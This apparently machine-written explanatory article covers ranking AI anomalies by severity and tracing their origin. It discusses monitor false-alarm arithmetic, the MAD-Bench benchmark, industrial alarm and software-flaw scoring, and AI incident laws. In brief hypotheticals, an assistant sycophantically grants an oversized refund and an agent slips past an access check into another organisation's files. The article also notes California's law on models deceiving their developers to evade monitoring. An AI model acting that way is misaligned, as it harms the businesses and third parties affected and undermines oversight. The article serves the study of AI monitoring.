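# Ranking anomalies in machine-learning systems by severity and tracing where they come from

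## Anomaly, severity and origin: the terms and the arithmetic

Anomaly detection means finding inputs, outputs or actions that depart from what a system normally receives or does. Banks use it to catch card fraud, and network administrators to catch intruders. Companies that run machine-learning systems also use it on the systems themselves. A monitor checks what a deployed model receives and does, and flags anything that looks unusual. Somebody then has to find out how much the anomaly matters and what caused it.

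Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) list both tasks as open research directions in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*. They write that organisations running hazardous systems need candidate explanations of how an anomaly arose, so detectors could help identify its origin or location. Other work could help with triage, or deciding which flagged cases people examine first, later or never, and could separate negligible nuisances from potential hazards. They cover these proposals in three sentences of a long paper and offer no method of their own for either task.

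Researchers call nuclear power plants, aircraft carriers and air traffic control high-reliability organisations because these run complex, dangerous equipment and still mostly avoid catastrophe. Hendrycks and colleagues expected that similar organisations might one day operate powerful machine-learning systems. They drew on Dietterich's *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (2018), which summarised field studies of how such organisations work. Staff report every mistake and anomaly and study near misses, because they assume that nobody has yet seen the worst failure modes. The organisations also recruit people with different expertise so that any odd event gets several competing interpretations. They therefore need a way to choose which anomalies to investigate, as well as candidate explanations to test.

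The idea is still in use. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) applies the same principles to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision. The complaint behind the idea also persists. In *Challenges to the monitoring of deployed AI systems* (2026), a report for the US standards institute NIST, Rao, Keller and colleagues quote practitioners who repeatedly ask for guidance on monitoring methods.

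### Score, severity and risk

Most detectors produce an anomaly score, a number for how far something departs from normal. *TORAI* (2026), a tool for tracing faults in software made up of many small services, computes one in a common way. It calculates the mean and standard deviation of each measurement during normal operation. During a fault, it calculates how many standard deviations each new value is from the mean, in either direction, and keeps the largest result. *TORAI* calls this result a severity score, although the formula includes no measure of harm.

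Suppose a server's memory use is normally 40%, with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. A rise to 45% scores 10, or 10 standard deviations above normal, but may not harm anyone. Suppose also that a payment service normally rejects 2% of transactions, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. A rise to 8% scores only 3, but about one customer in twelve cannot pay.

Severity is how much harm an anomaly does or could do if it is real. Anomaly scores and severity sometimes rise together. *Performance Metric for Multiple Anomaly Score Distributions with Discrete Severity Levels* (2024) assumes that higher scores mean greater severity and tests this on vibration data from a test bed. The assumption is reasonable there, because a machine that shakes harder may well be in worse condition, but it is a poor one to apply to a chatbot.

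People also distinguish how surprising an anomaly is from how severe it is. For *CAVE* (2025), a collection of images that violate common sense, people rated surprise and severity on separate five-point scales. Things that appeared where they didn't belong scored high on both. Missing things stood out for severity, odd text stood out for surprise, and breaks in a uniform pattern ranked low on both.

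Article 3 of the European Union's AI Act defines risk as the probability that harm occurs combined with the severity of that harm. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) instead divides risk into hazard × exposure × vulnerability, where the multiplication sign only indicates that the factors interact. This division explains why nobody can judge severity from an output alone. An agent's command to delete a database does no damage in a test environment but a great deal on a live system with no backup, because exposure and vulnerability differ.

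### Alarm load

Suppose a monitor checks 1,000,000 interactions, of which 100 are harmful. It has 99% recall (it flags 99% of the harmful interactions) and a 1% false-alarm rate (it also flags 1% of the harmless ones). It therefore raises 99 correct flags and 9,999 false ones, so about 1% of its roughly 10,100 flags are correct. At twelve flags an hour, a working rate from the security literature, one analyst would need about 840 hours to review them all.

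The cause is the base rate, the share of all cases that are harmful. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) illustrates the same arithmetic with a medical test that is 99% accurate for a disease that one person in 10,000 has. A patient who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill.

He then imagined a small computer network that writes 1,000,000 log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which touches ten records. Even if a detector catches every intrusion, its false-alarm rate must be as low as 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. If it catches only 70% of intrusions at that false-alarm rate, the share of real alarms falls to about 58%. If it catches every intrusion but its false-alarm rate rises to 1 in 1,000, the share falls to around 2%. When harmful cases are this rare, almost all of the improvement in that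 share has to come from reducing false alarms.

People make the problem worse because they start to ignore alarms when many are false. Hendrycks and colleagues call for low false-alarm rates to prevent this alarm fatigue. Axelsson found no experiments on security staff, but concluded from research on power stations and factories that most operators would stop trusting a device altogether well before half its alarms were false.

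"False-alarm rate" has no settled meaning, so published figures need care. Dietterich reports that South Wales Police, over 15 deployments of face recognition, caught 234 wanted people and had 2,451 false alarms, "a false alarm rate of 91.3%". That figure is the share of alarms that were false. In Axelsson's sense, the rate is false alarms divided by all the innocent faces the cameras scanned, which would be lower, probably by a wide margin. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, collected several incompatible formulas for the term, some of which count missed attacks even though these set off no alarm.

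Erbacher also calculated how many analysts a seemingly low false-alarm rate would require. With 2.5 terabytes of incoming traffic a day and false alarms on 0.37% of data packets, a detector produces about 443,000 false alarms an hour. If each analyst handles twelve alerts an hour, every shift needs nearly 37,000 analysts. The number is extreme partly because he counts each packet as a separate case, and he concedes that grouping packets into sessions eases the problem. His more useful finding is that nobody had validated researchers' common claim that analysts can dismiss most false alarms at a glance.

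The unit of counting matters even more for AI agents. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) defines false-alarm risk as the probability that a monitor raises an alarm at any step of a safe sequence, and missed-detection risk as the probability that it raises none during an unsafe one. If a monitor has a 1% chance of a false alarm at each step, independent of the other steps, it will flag about 63% of safe hundred-step sequences.

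*StepShield* (2026), a benchmark for agent monitors, gives a more hopeful figure: about 60% of its best detector's alerts are real. That detector, a language model acting as judge, catches 95.4% of rogue runs with a 5.6% false-alarm rate. For a pattern-matching detector with a 78% false-alarm rate, only 9% of alerts are real. But these shares depend on how common rogue runs are, and they make up 8.1% of the test set, a proportion that *StepShield* treats as realistic. If one run in 10,000 were rogue, fewer than two in every thousand of the judge's alerts would be real at the same error rates.

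OpenAI's monitoring results look closer to the rarer case. According to the trade outlet SecurityBrief New Zealand, the company reported in March 2026 that it had monitored tens of millions of internal coding runs over five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them from deliberate tests, and no real conversation reached the top severity level. These counts can't establish the base rate, because nobody knows what the monitor missed, but they are hard to reconcile with one bad run in twelve.

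### Ranking flags by expected loss

When there are more flags than reviewers, the usual advice is to sort by expected loss, which is the probability that the harm occurs multiplied by its size. For example, a flag with probability 0.9 and a loss of 1, in whatever unit the organisation uses, has an expected loss of 0.9. A second flag with probability 0.02 and a loss of 1,000 has an expected loss of 20. The reviewer therefore checks the second flag first, even though they will find nothing 98 times out of 100 and a queue sorted by probability alone would put it last.

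Sorting by severity label can go wrong in the opposite direction. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) compares two fuel leaks. One spills an ounce five times an hour and the other spills ten pounds once a week. Under a US military standard, both would arguably get the highest frequency rating, but a one-ounce spill is rated negligible and a ten-pound spill marginal or critical, so the weekly leak ranks as the higher risk. Over a week, the frequent leak loses 840 ounces, or 52.5 pounds, more than five times as much as the weekly one.

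Expected loss depends on an estimate of the loss, and for a new kind of anomaly that estimate may be little better than a guess. In the two-flag example, the unlikely flag stays ahead until its true loss drops below 45, so a reviewer could overstate the loss by a factor of 22 without changing the order. Guesses about unprecedented harms can miss by more than that. Sorting thousands of flags by estimated loss also adds a bias, because it tends to move flags with overestimated losses to the top, where reviewers spend their time.

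If one number is inflated enough, it can dominate every decision. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay on catastrophic risk, discusses this objection, which philosophers call Pascal's mugging. If tiny probabilities count, a large enough claimed loss would seem to prohibit almost anything. The essay replies that the objection has no bearing on the present debate about AI, because the probabilities of disaster people propose are far from tiny. The same reply would work for a flag with a probability of 0.02, but not for one with a probability of one in a billion and a loss in the trillions. In that case, it would be safer to give the loss as a range and check whether the flag keeps its rank at the low end.

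Tiny probabilities have a separate defect, which Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, set out. An analyst who puts a catastrophe at one in a billion has really given its probability on the assumption that the analysis is sound. With X for the catastrophe and A for a sound argument, the full probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

Suppose the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and that if it is flawed, the catastrophe has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening. The total chance of catastrophe is then just over one in a million, which is about a thousand times the original figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

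The same correction barely changes a probability of 0.02. In triage, it therefore matters most when a monitor assigns a near-zero probability to a severe anomaly.

### What counts as an origin

The origin of an anomaly is the part of the system, or of its history, that, if changed, would have prevented the anomaly. The counterfactual test is whether the anomaly would still happen if only that part were changed.

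A shop's support assistant might refund £5,000 on a £50 order after the customer writes that a colleague promised the money. The customer's message is the trigger. The underlying cause is training that favoured answers customers liked, which taught the model to agree with them. The condition that lets the mistake through is payment software that accepts refunds larger than the order. Changing any one of the three would prevent the overpayment, so all three pass the test.

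For this reason, Hendrycks and Mazeika warn against looking for a single "root cause". They argue that older methods of hazard analysis assume a straight chain of events, while complex systems have feedback loops and several causes at once, so it is more useful to ask how various factors contributed. The choice of repair depends on the factor being addressed. A refund limit stops this loss the same day, but the model will still agree with customers about everything else.

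The test has two limitations. Unplugging the server would also have prevented the refund, so a useful alteration has to leave normal behaviour intact. If a standing instruction and the training were each enough to make the assistant agree, removing only one would not change the outcome, and an investigator who tested them one at a time would wrongly rule out both.

Software engineers can often trace a fault to a line of code. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the causes of errors are hard to localise in machine-learning systems because these run on learned weights and lack the separate modules that make ordinary programs manageable. Some causes lie in training, which for a language model usually runs in stages. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains it on example answers to imitate.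 Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it on pairs of answers, one marked as preferred, without a separate reward model. Reinforcement learning (RL) gives the model's own outputs a score, called the reward signal, and makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers often apply several of these in turn, so a behaviour can first appear in one stage and become stronger in another.

| Where an origin can lie | An alteration that tests it |
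|---|---|
| Input text, including documents the system reads | Reword or delete the suspect passage and run the system again |
| System prompt, the standing instructions placed before the user's message | Remove the suspect instruction |
| Serving software, which runs the model and delivers its answers | Run the same model on an earlier version |
| Training data | Train again without the suspect examples |
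| Reward signal | Train again with a corrected score |
| Another agent or person | Block or replace that party's messages |

Investigators often cannot make the alteration they want, so they rely on weaker evidence, the weakest being co-occurrence. For example, oversized refunds may have begun in the week the shop updated its model, but a sale that began the same week could also explain them.

A matched comparison pairs each conversation from before the update with one from after it that is alike in product, price and wording. If the matching is good, this rules out the sale as an explanation, though the pairs may still differ in something nobody recorded.

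Changing the suspected part is a stronger test because the investigator controls what differs. The shop could swap the old model back in and replay the same conversations many times, since language models usually pick their words partly at random. If the refunds stop, the new model is the cause, but the test doesn't show which training data or reward made it behave that way. A fix can also mislead, because an added instruction never to exceed the order price may stop the refunds without revealing where the behavior came from.

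Retraining without the suspected data or reward directly tests whether it caused the anomaly, and is the best evidence available for behavior learned in training. Because retraining takes a lot of compute, researchers often repeat only the last stage or use a smaller model, and then have to argue that the result applies to the original model. A single retrained copy is also weak evidence, because two training runs can differ by chance. Researchers can test for a fault in the serving software without retraining, by replacing the software and keeping the same model.

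## Do anomaly scores track severity? The MAD-Bench experiment

The detector computes an anomaly score for every case. Ranking by expected loss takes more work, because somebody has to estimate the harm. If high scores reliably went with serious harm, reviewers could skip that estimate and work down from the highest score. In *Are Anomaly Scores Telling the Whole Story?*, Cao, Trinh and colleagues (2024) tested whether this works for image detectors.

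Standard tests divide images into normal and anomalous. Cao and colleagues built a benchmark, MAD-Bench (for "multilevel anomaly detection"), that also sorts the anomalies by severity, with normal images at level 0 and increasingly severe anomalies at levels 1 to n. A detector trains only on level 0, so it has no examples of mild or serious anomalies to learn from. It then scores images from every level, and its scores should rise with the level.

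| Dataset | Images | Levels | Anomalies, from least to most severe | Source of the levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiDogs | 9,500 | 5 | Another breed of dog, a cat, a bird, a flower | Cao and colleagues |
| MVTec (factory products) | 5,073 | 4 | Cheap to costly defects | Cao and colleagues |
| VisA (factory products) | 7,874 | 4 | Cheap to costly defects | Cao and colleagues |
| SkinLesion | 2,469 | 4 | Benign, precancerous, cancerous | Cao and colleagues |
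| DRD (photographs of the retina) | 4,500 | 5 | Mild to advanced diabetic eye disease | Original dataset |
| Covid19 (chest X-rays) | 1,364 | 7 | Slight damage to damage across more than 85% of the lungs | Original dataset |

For the four datasets without severity labels, Cao and colleagues assigned a level to each class of anomaly and left out any class they could not place. Every image in a class has the same level, even if some are worse than others. They graded factory defects by their own estimate of the economic impact. The dog levels measure how far an image is from the normal class, which is much closer to an anomaly score than to severity, since a flower does no more harm than a cat.

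### Counting correctly ordered pairs

The benchmark's main measure is the C-index. It takes every pair of test items from different levels and counts how often the more severe item has the higher score:

C = (pairs in which the more severe item scores higher) / (all pairs from different levels).

Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose a detector scores five cables:

| Cable | Level | Score |
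|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0 | 10 |
| Sound | 0 | 15 |
| Stained cover | 1 | 60 |
| Torn cover | 2 | 70 |
| Severed wire | 3 | 40 |

Five cables make ten pairs, but the two sound cables share a severity level, so only nine pairs count. All three faulty cables score above both sound ones, which gives six correct pairs. The torn cover also scores above the stained one, which gives a seventh. The severed wire scores below both other faults, so the last two pairs are wrong. C is therefore 7/9, or about 0.78.

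AUROC, the usual measure for detectors, is the chance that a random anomaly outscores a random normal item. It uses only the first six pairs, so this detector gets a perfect 1 even though it ranks the worst of the three faults below the other two.

Kendall's tau-b, which runs from −1 to 1, subtracts the number of wrongly ordered pairs from the number of correctly ordered ones and adjusts for ties. Here tau-b is (7 − 2)/√(9 × 10), or about 0.53. Moving the severed wire to the top would raise it only to about 0.95, because the 10 includes the pair of sound cables, and tau-b reaches 1 only if items at the same severity level also have identical scores.

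The paper's C-index formula gives no credit when two items from different levels tie, but the results suggest that the actual calculation gave half credit. On one product, Claude 3 Haiku has a C-index of exactly 50% and an undefined tau-b, as would happen if every image got the same score and ties earned half credit.

### What the detectors and language models scored

Cao and colleagues tested ten conventional detectors, which learn what normal images look like and score how far a new image departs from that. They also tested four multimodal language models, which accept images as well as text: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku. Each language model received three normal images and one to judge, and gave a score from 0 to 100. The prompt defined the severity scale. For factory products, 1–30 meant minor defects that are easy to repair, and 71–100 meant defects that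 could make the item unusable.

GPT-4o had the highest average C-index, at 81.2%. The best conventional detector, RRD, averaged 76.1%. It looks for places where a "student" network departs from its "teacher". About half of GPT-4o's lead comes from the dog photographs, where it scored 95.9% and RRD scored 78.5%. Without the dog photographs, the averages are 78.3% and 75.7%. The comparison is also uneven because the language models had the grading scale in their prompt, which conventional detectors cannot use. GPT-4o also depended heavily on the normal images, and its average fell to 66.4% without them.

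Conventional detectors did poorly on both medical datasets with ready-made severity labels, scoring at most 65.9% on retinas and 67.0% on chest X-rays. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did much better on the X-rays, at 80.5%, but only slightly better on the retinas, at 69.3%. Much of the difficulty with retinas is in detecting disease, before grading it, because no model had an AUROC above 53% at distinguishing the mildest disease from healthy eyes.

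A model can also have a good C-index and still give the wrong scores. Cao, Trinh and colleagues (2026), who later published the benchmark under the same title at a computer-vision workshop, include an X-ray from the most severe level, with more than 85% of the lungs affected. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both scored it 75, although the prompt assigned such cases a score of 86–100. A hospital that escalated only scores above 85 would miss this patient even if the ranking were perfect.

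Users often want to ignore light anomalies, such as a harmless mole. Cao and colleagues simulated this by counting the lower severity levels as normal at test time, without retraining the models. Detection became worse for almost every model, because many gave light and serious anomalies similarly high scores. GPT-4o performed about as well as before on several datasets. Detection improved on the retina images, but only because the models already scored mildly diseased eyes about as low as healthy ones.

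The rankings also got much worse when Cao and colleagues added random noise to the skin images. RRD's C-index fell from 82.5% to 48.4%, and GPT-4o's fell from 85.6% to 54.7%.

### The bias towards large anomalies

Both factory datasets come with outlines of each defect. Cao and colleagues used these to grade the defects a second time, by area instead of economic impact, and compared the same anomaly scores with both gradings. On MVTec, the scores from a detector called PNI had a C-index of 78.91% against impact and 88.75% against area. The scores from all seven conventional detectors in this comparison followed area more closely than impact on both datasets.

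This bias towards area does little harm when larger flaws are more severe, as with surface scratches. Cao and colleagues give a severed electrical wire as a counterexample, since the break may cover very few pixels and still make the product unusable. A detector with this bias would rank the severed wire below a large stain.

They conclude that language models have less of this bias. The VisA results seem to support this, since GPT-4o's C-indexes against area and impact differ by only 0.4 points. On MVTec, however, GPT-4o's C-index was 89.05% against area, the highest of any model, and 83.52% against impact. Language models can also miss small defects because of image resizing. *A Hybrid Vision-Language Architecture for Automated Defect Reasoning and Report Generation* (2026) points out that many of them shrink each image to 336 pixels across or fewer. This nearly halves each dimension of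 a 640-pixel inspection photograph, which can be enough to hide a small flaw.

### Taking the normal images out

Cao and colleagues ranked all fourteen models by AUROC and again by C-index, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.973, where 1 means identical. Part of that correlation is built in, because the C-index includes every pair that AUROC uses. Those pairs make up 40% of the C-index's total for the dogs and retinas and 51% for the skin images. The correlation is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that a good detector already ranks severity well and that a separate measure is unnecessary.

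The paper gives the number of images at each severity level, which is enough to calculate how well a model orders the anomalies relative to each other. PatchCore, a detector that compares each image with stored samples of normal ones, has an AUROC of 100% on the skin images and a C-index of 76.6%. It scores the more dangerous lesion higher in about 52% of lesion pairs, compared with 50% for random ordering. A detector that separated lesions from normal images perfectly but ordered the lesions at random would still have a C-index of 75.7%. RRD orders about 64% of the lesion pairs correctly, and GPT-4o about 71%.

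Even PatchCore's perfect AUROC may overstate how well it detects lesions. The images of healthy skin came from one online collection and the images of lesions from a medical archive, so a detector could separate them by differences in the photography.

The dog photographs allow a cleaner test, because every level has 500 images. Across the fourteen models, the correlation between AUROC and C-index is 0.92 when the severity ranking includes normal images and 0.56 when it includes only anomalies. Among the ten conventional detectors, it falls from 0.89 to 0.27. IGD was the best conventional detector at telling the normal breed from everything else, with an AUROC of 95.0%, but it ordered only 59% of the pairs of anomalies correctly. RRD had an AUROC of 81.7% and ordered 76% correctly.

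On the retinas, the same calculation only lowers the correlation among conventional detectors from 0.96 to 0.88, probably because this disease causes more visible damage as it gets worse. So a good detector can rank severity when more severe cases mostly just look less normal. For lesions and factory faults, a reviewer who sorts by score could get a nearly random order, even if the detector has a high AUROC.

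### One model to detect, another to grade

Cao and colleagues suggest using a conventional detector to find anomalies and a language model to grade the severity of only those anomalies, but they did not build or test this design. On factory products, conventional detectors find anomalies better than language models do.

The MAD-Bench results lend this some support. On VisA, GPT-4o has a C-index of 77.7%, compared with 89.8% for RD4AD, the best conventional detector there. But among the defects alone, averaged over the nine products, GPT-4o orders about 72% of pairs correctly and RD4AD about 69%, so GPT-4o's whole deficit comes from detection. RD4AD has an AUROC above 96% on each of the three VisA sets of circuit boards, but it correctly orders only 55%, 39% and 47% of the pairs of faulty boards in them.

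A two-stage system has its own weakness, since the grader never receives the anomalies that the detector misses and may receive the rest poorly outlined. In *MAOL*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured the second problem on circuit boards. Their detector outlines each defect, and a second network sorts it into one of four grades, from acceptable to grossly defective. The grader was right 93.5% of the time with outlines drawn by people and 84.8% of the time with the detector's outlines. An ordinary classifier used in place of the second network dropped from 70.7% to 34.0%. In one example, the detector split a single defect into several boxes, and every grader they compared got it wrong.

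Two of their design choices explain most of the difference. During training they shifted the outlines slightly at random so that the grader would learn to handle imprecise ones, and this alone raised accuracy on the detector's outlines from 76.5% to 84.8%. They also gave the grader measurements of each defect's size, shape and contrast, which produced the largest gain, from 55.8% to 72.5%. So size helps predict severity, provided the system also learns how much size matters for each kind of defect. A fixed rule based on such measurements reached only 29.7%. These figures are probably slightly too high, because Wang and colleagues used the same 554 defects to choose the best version of their grader and to report its accuracy.

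Their grader also learned from 1,992 defects that already had severity grades. A new kind of anomaly has no graded examples, which is the main reason to use a language model as the second stage.

### Severity grading since 2024

How far a language model can be trusted to grade severity depends on the subject. GPT-4o and InternVL agreed strongly with the average human severity rating on the everyday oddities in *CAVE*. Industrial inspection takes specialist knowledge, and *A Hybrid Vision-Language Architecture* warns that general-purpose models write fluent inspection reports but get the urgency wrong. An alternative is to train one model to find, outline and describe defects, as *GenAU* (2026) does, but this makes detection somewhat worse, so there is still a reason to use a separate detector.

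Researchers have also found better ways to get a score out of a language model. If a model gives one image a 56% probability of being anomalous and another 94%, it will answer "yes" to both. Song and Lee (2026), in *A VLM Answer Is Not an Anomaly Score*, preserved this difference by multiplying each possible answer by the probability the model gave it and adding up the results, instead of taking only the most likely answer. On VisA, this raised the average AUROC of four open models from 63.1% to 83.1%. A finer answer scale did not solve the problem. On surveillance video, the models used an average of about 13 of the 91 available answers.

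GPT-4o's weak detection on VisA in MAD-Bench may therefore be partly an artefact of asking it for a single number. But Song and Lee tested other models, and only on telling normal from anomalous, so their result doesn't show that their method improves severity rankings. *Probe-VAD* (2026) comes closer to grading severity. It gives a model several statements of increasing severity about a video clip and combines the probabilities. Using more statements improved the rankings, and a moderate number gave most of the gain, but these rankings also compare anomalous clips with normal ones.

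The workshop version of MAD-Bench repeats the 2024 results for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and adds no newer models, so its figures are little evidence of what a current model could do.

The word "severity" is unreliable in newer work too. The four tiers of the "severity" output in *FoMo X* (2026) describe how clear-cut a case is, from surely normal to surely an outlier. *From Noise to Signal* (2026), a comparison of detectors for security logs, graded its test scenarios from 0 to 5 by how suspicious they were. But it merged grades 0 and 1 into "normal" and 2 to 5 into "anomaly" before comparing the detectors, so it would not penalize a detector for ranking the worst attack below a mildly suspicious login.

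## Rules that assign severity: plant alarms, software flaws and AI incident laws

Many industries rank events by written rules instead of anomaly scores. Chemical plants have rules for control-room alarms, software companies have them for security flaws, and legislators in the European Union, California and New York have now written rules for AI incidents. This section uses two invented events to compare these rules.

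In the first, an AI agent on a routine task gets past a faulty access check on another organisation's server and opens non-public files, but copies nothing. In the second, an assistant that advises people on state benefits understates each person's entitlement by about $3. It advises a million people a day for ten days, so ten million people lose about $30 million in total.

### Control-room alarms

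On 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water escaped through it. A light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators thought it meant the valve had closed. The presidential commission on the accident, chaired by John Kemeny, found that more than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes and that the plant had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. The printer that logged the alarms fell more than two hours behind. The operators thought the reactor held too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted.

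Nuclear regulators reviewed control-room design after the accident. Refineries and chemical plants got their own guidance after an explosion at Texaco's Milford Haven refinery in Wales in 1994. According to Britain's Health and Safety Executive, two operators there received 275 alarms in the last eleven minutes before the explosion, and 87% of the plant's alarms had high priority. EEMUA, a British association of industrial equipment users, published its alarm guide, EEMUA 191, in 1999. The International Society of Automation published a standard, ISA-18.2, in 2009.

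Under ISA-18.2, a signal is an alarm only if an operator has to respond to it in time. A plant's engineers and operators go through the proposed alarms one by one. For each, they write down the likely cause, the correct response, what would happen if nobody responded, and how long the operator has. The last two items determine the priority. Companies set their own limits, but a simplified grid could look like this:

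| Consequence if nobody responds | More than 30 minutes left | 10 to 30 minutes left | Less than 10 minutes left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | No alarm | Low | Low |
| Major | Low | Medium | High |
| Severe | Medium | High | High |

In this grid, a major consequence five minutes away outranks a severe one an hour away. Expected loss doesn't account for time, so it would put the severe case first even if the reviewer could easily deal with the major one and then return to the severe one.

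Both documents recommend that about 80% of alarms have low priority, 15% medium and 5% high. ISA-18.2 treats about 150 alarms a day as an acceptable load for one operator, of which seven or eight would be high priority at those shares. The team can check its ratings against these shares. If 40% of the alarms are rated high, the team has probably overstated the consequences, and operators will learn little from the label.

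Shares help less in an alarm flood, which ISA-18.2 defines as more than ten alarms in ten minutes. Engineers deal with floods partly by suppressing alarms that carry no new information, such as a low-flow alarm on a pump that has just shut down.

The method depends on knowing in advance what each alarm means and what the operator should do about it. A refinery has a fixed set of sensors, so a team can work through them one by one. Nobody can cover everything a chatbot might do this way, but a company could probably cover the tools it gives an agent, such as access to files or payments.

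### Software flaws: a score or an action

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates security flaws from 0 to 10. FIRST, an international association of security response teams, maintains it. Most published scores are "base" scores, which combine how easily an attacker could use the flaw with how much damage it would allow. In version 3.1, for a flaw whose effects stay within the vulnerable component, the calculation is:

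Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)]

Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

Base score = Impact + Exploitability, rounded up to one decimal place, with a maximum of 10.

C, I and A stand for the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Each is 0 for no loss, 0.22 for a low loss and 0.56 for a high one. The other four stand for the attacker's route, the difficulty of the attack, the privileges it needs and whether a user has to help. If there is no impact, the score is 0.

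An attacker can exploit the faulty access check in the first event over the internet, with little difficulty, without an account and without anyone's help. CVSS weights these four properties at 0.85, 0.77, 0.85 and 0.85, so exploitability is about 3.9. If the flaw exposes every file but does not let anyone change or delete them, impact is about 3.6 and the base score is 7.5, which CVSS rates "high". If the flaw exposes only a few unimportant files, the score drops to 5.3, or "medium".

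A flaw that scores 7.5 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) would score 7.5 even if nobody ever found it. FIRST, which maintains CVSS, warns in its user guide that the system measures severity, not risk, but many organisations use it to decide which flaws to repair first. *Towards Improving CVSS* (2018), by Spring, Hatleback and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, objects to this practice and also to the formula, because it turns ordered labels such as "low" and "high" into numbers and does arithmetic on them without a published justification. Version 4.0, released in 2023, replaced the formula with a table built from expert comparisons, but its base score still leaves out whether anyone is attacking the flaw.

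This omission matters because attackers exploit only about one in twenty published flaws, while roughly half of the version 3 scores in the main US database are high or critical. If roughly half of a plant's alarms were high priority, the plant would have to review its whole alarm list.

The same Carnegie Mellon group proposed an alternative in 2019, called Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC). It replaces the score with a decision tree whose branches end in actions. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has a version with four questions:

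- Is anyone exploiting the flaw, or is there only a published demonstration, or neither?
- Could an attacker automate the attack?
- Would the attacker get partial or total control?
- How much do the organisation's essential work and the public's well-being depend on the system (low, medium or high)?

The answers lead to one of four decisions. "Track" means repairing the flaw in the normal update cycle, and "Track*" adds closer monitoring. "Attend" means involving supervisors and repairing it sooner, and "Act" means involving senior managers and repairing it as soon as possible.

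Suppose an attack on the faulty access check is easy to automate and gives partial control, and the server is of medium importance. Before anyone exploits the flaw, the decision is Track. If an analyst counts the agent's visit as exploitation, the decision becomes Attend. The CVSS base score is 7.5 in both cases.

The tree has only 36 combinations of answers, so a manager who disagrees with a decision can find the answer that led to it. Its weakness is that it doesn't rank flaws within a category. The 36 outcomes are also judgements, like the weights in CVSS, but they are much easier to inspect.

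### What the AI incident laws cover

Article 3(49) of the EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's online copy, defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of these:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
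- serious harm to property or the environment.

The two American laws apply to developers of frontier models, which they define as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or an act such as theft or assault without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

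The bill then lists four kinds of "critical safety incident" that developers must report:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, if this results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

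New York's RAISE Act has the same four triggers. Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and signed the amendments in March 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) says the amendments align the act with California's law, but the deadlines in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* still differ from California's.

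| | EU AI Act | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Frontier developers | Frontier developers |
| General deadline | 15 days after becoming aware of the incident | 15 days after discovering it | 72 hours after determining, or having reason to believe, that it occurred |
| Shorter deadlines | 10 days for a death; 2 days for disrupted critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement" | 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury |
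| In effect | In practice, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 |

Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) lists the 72-hour deadline and the "reasonable belief" standard among the legislators' main gains, because Hochul had proposed California's 15-day deadline and a requirement to report only definite incidents.

The EU deadlines are the latest dates by which providers may report. Under the European Commission's *Article 73*, providers must report as soon as they establish a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. If someone has died, they must report as soon as they suspect a link. They may send an incomplete report first and finish it later. They must also investigate, and must tell the authorities before altering the system in any way that could affect a later search for the cause. Immediately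 retraining or replacing a faulty model may destroy the evidence of where the fault came from.

California and New York require less information about an incident's origin. Their reporting forms must cover the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use of the model. They don't have to cover the cause. New York's regulator may add requirements for information after an incident.

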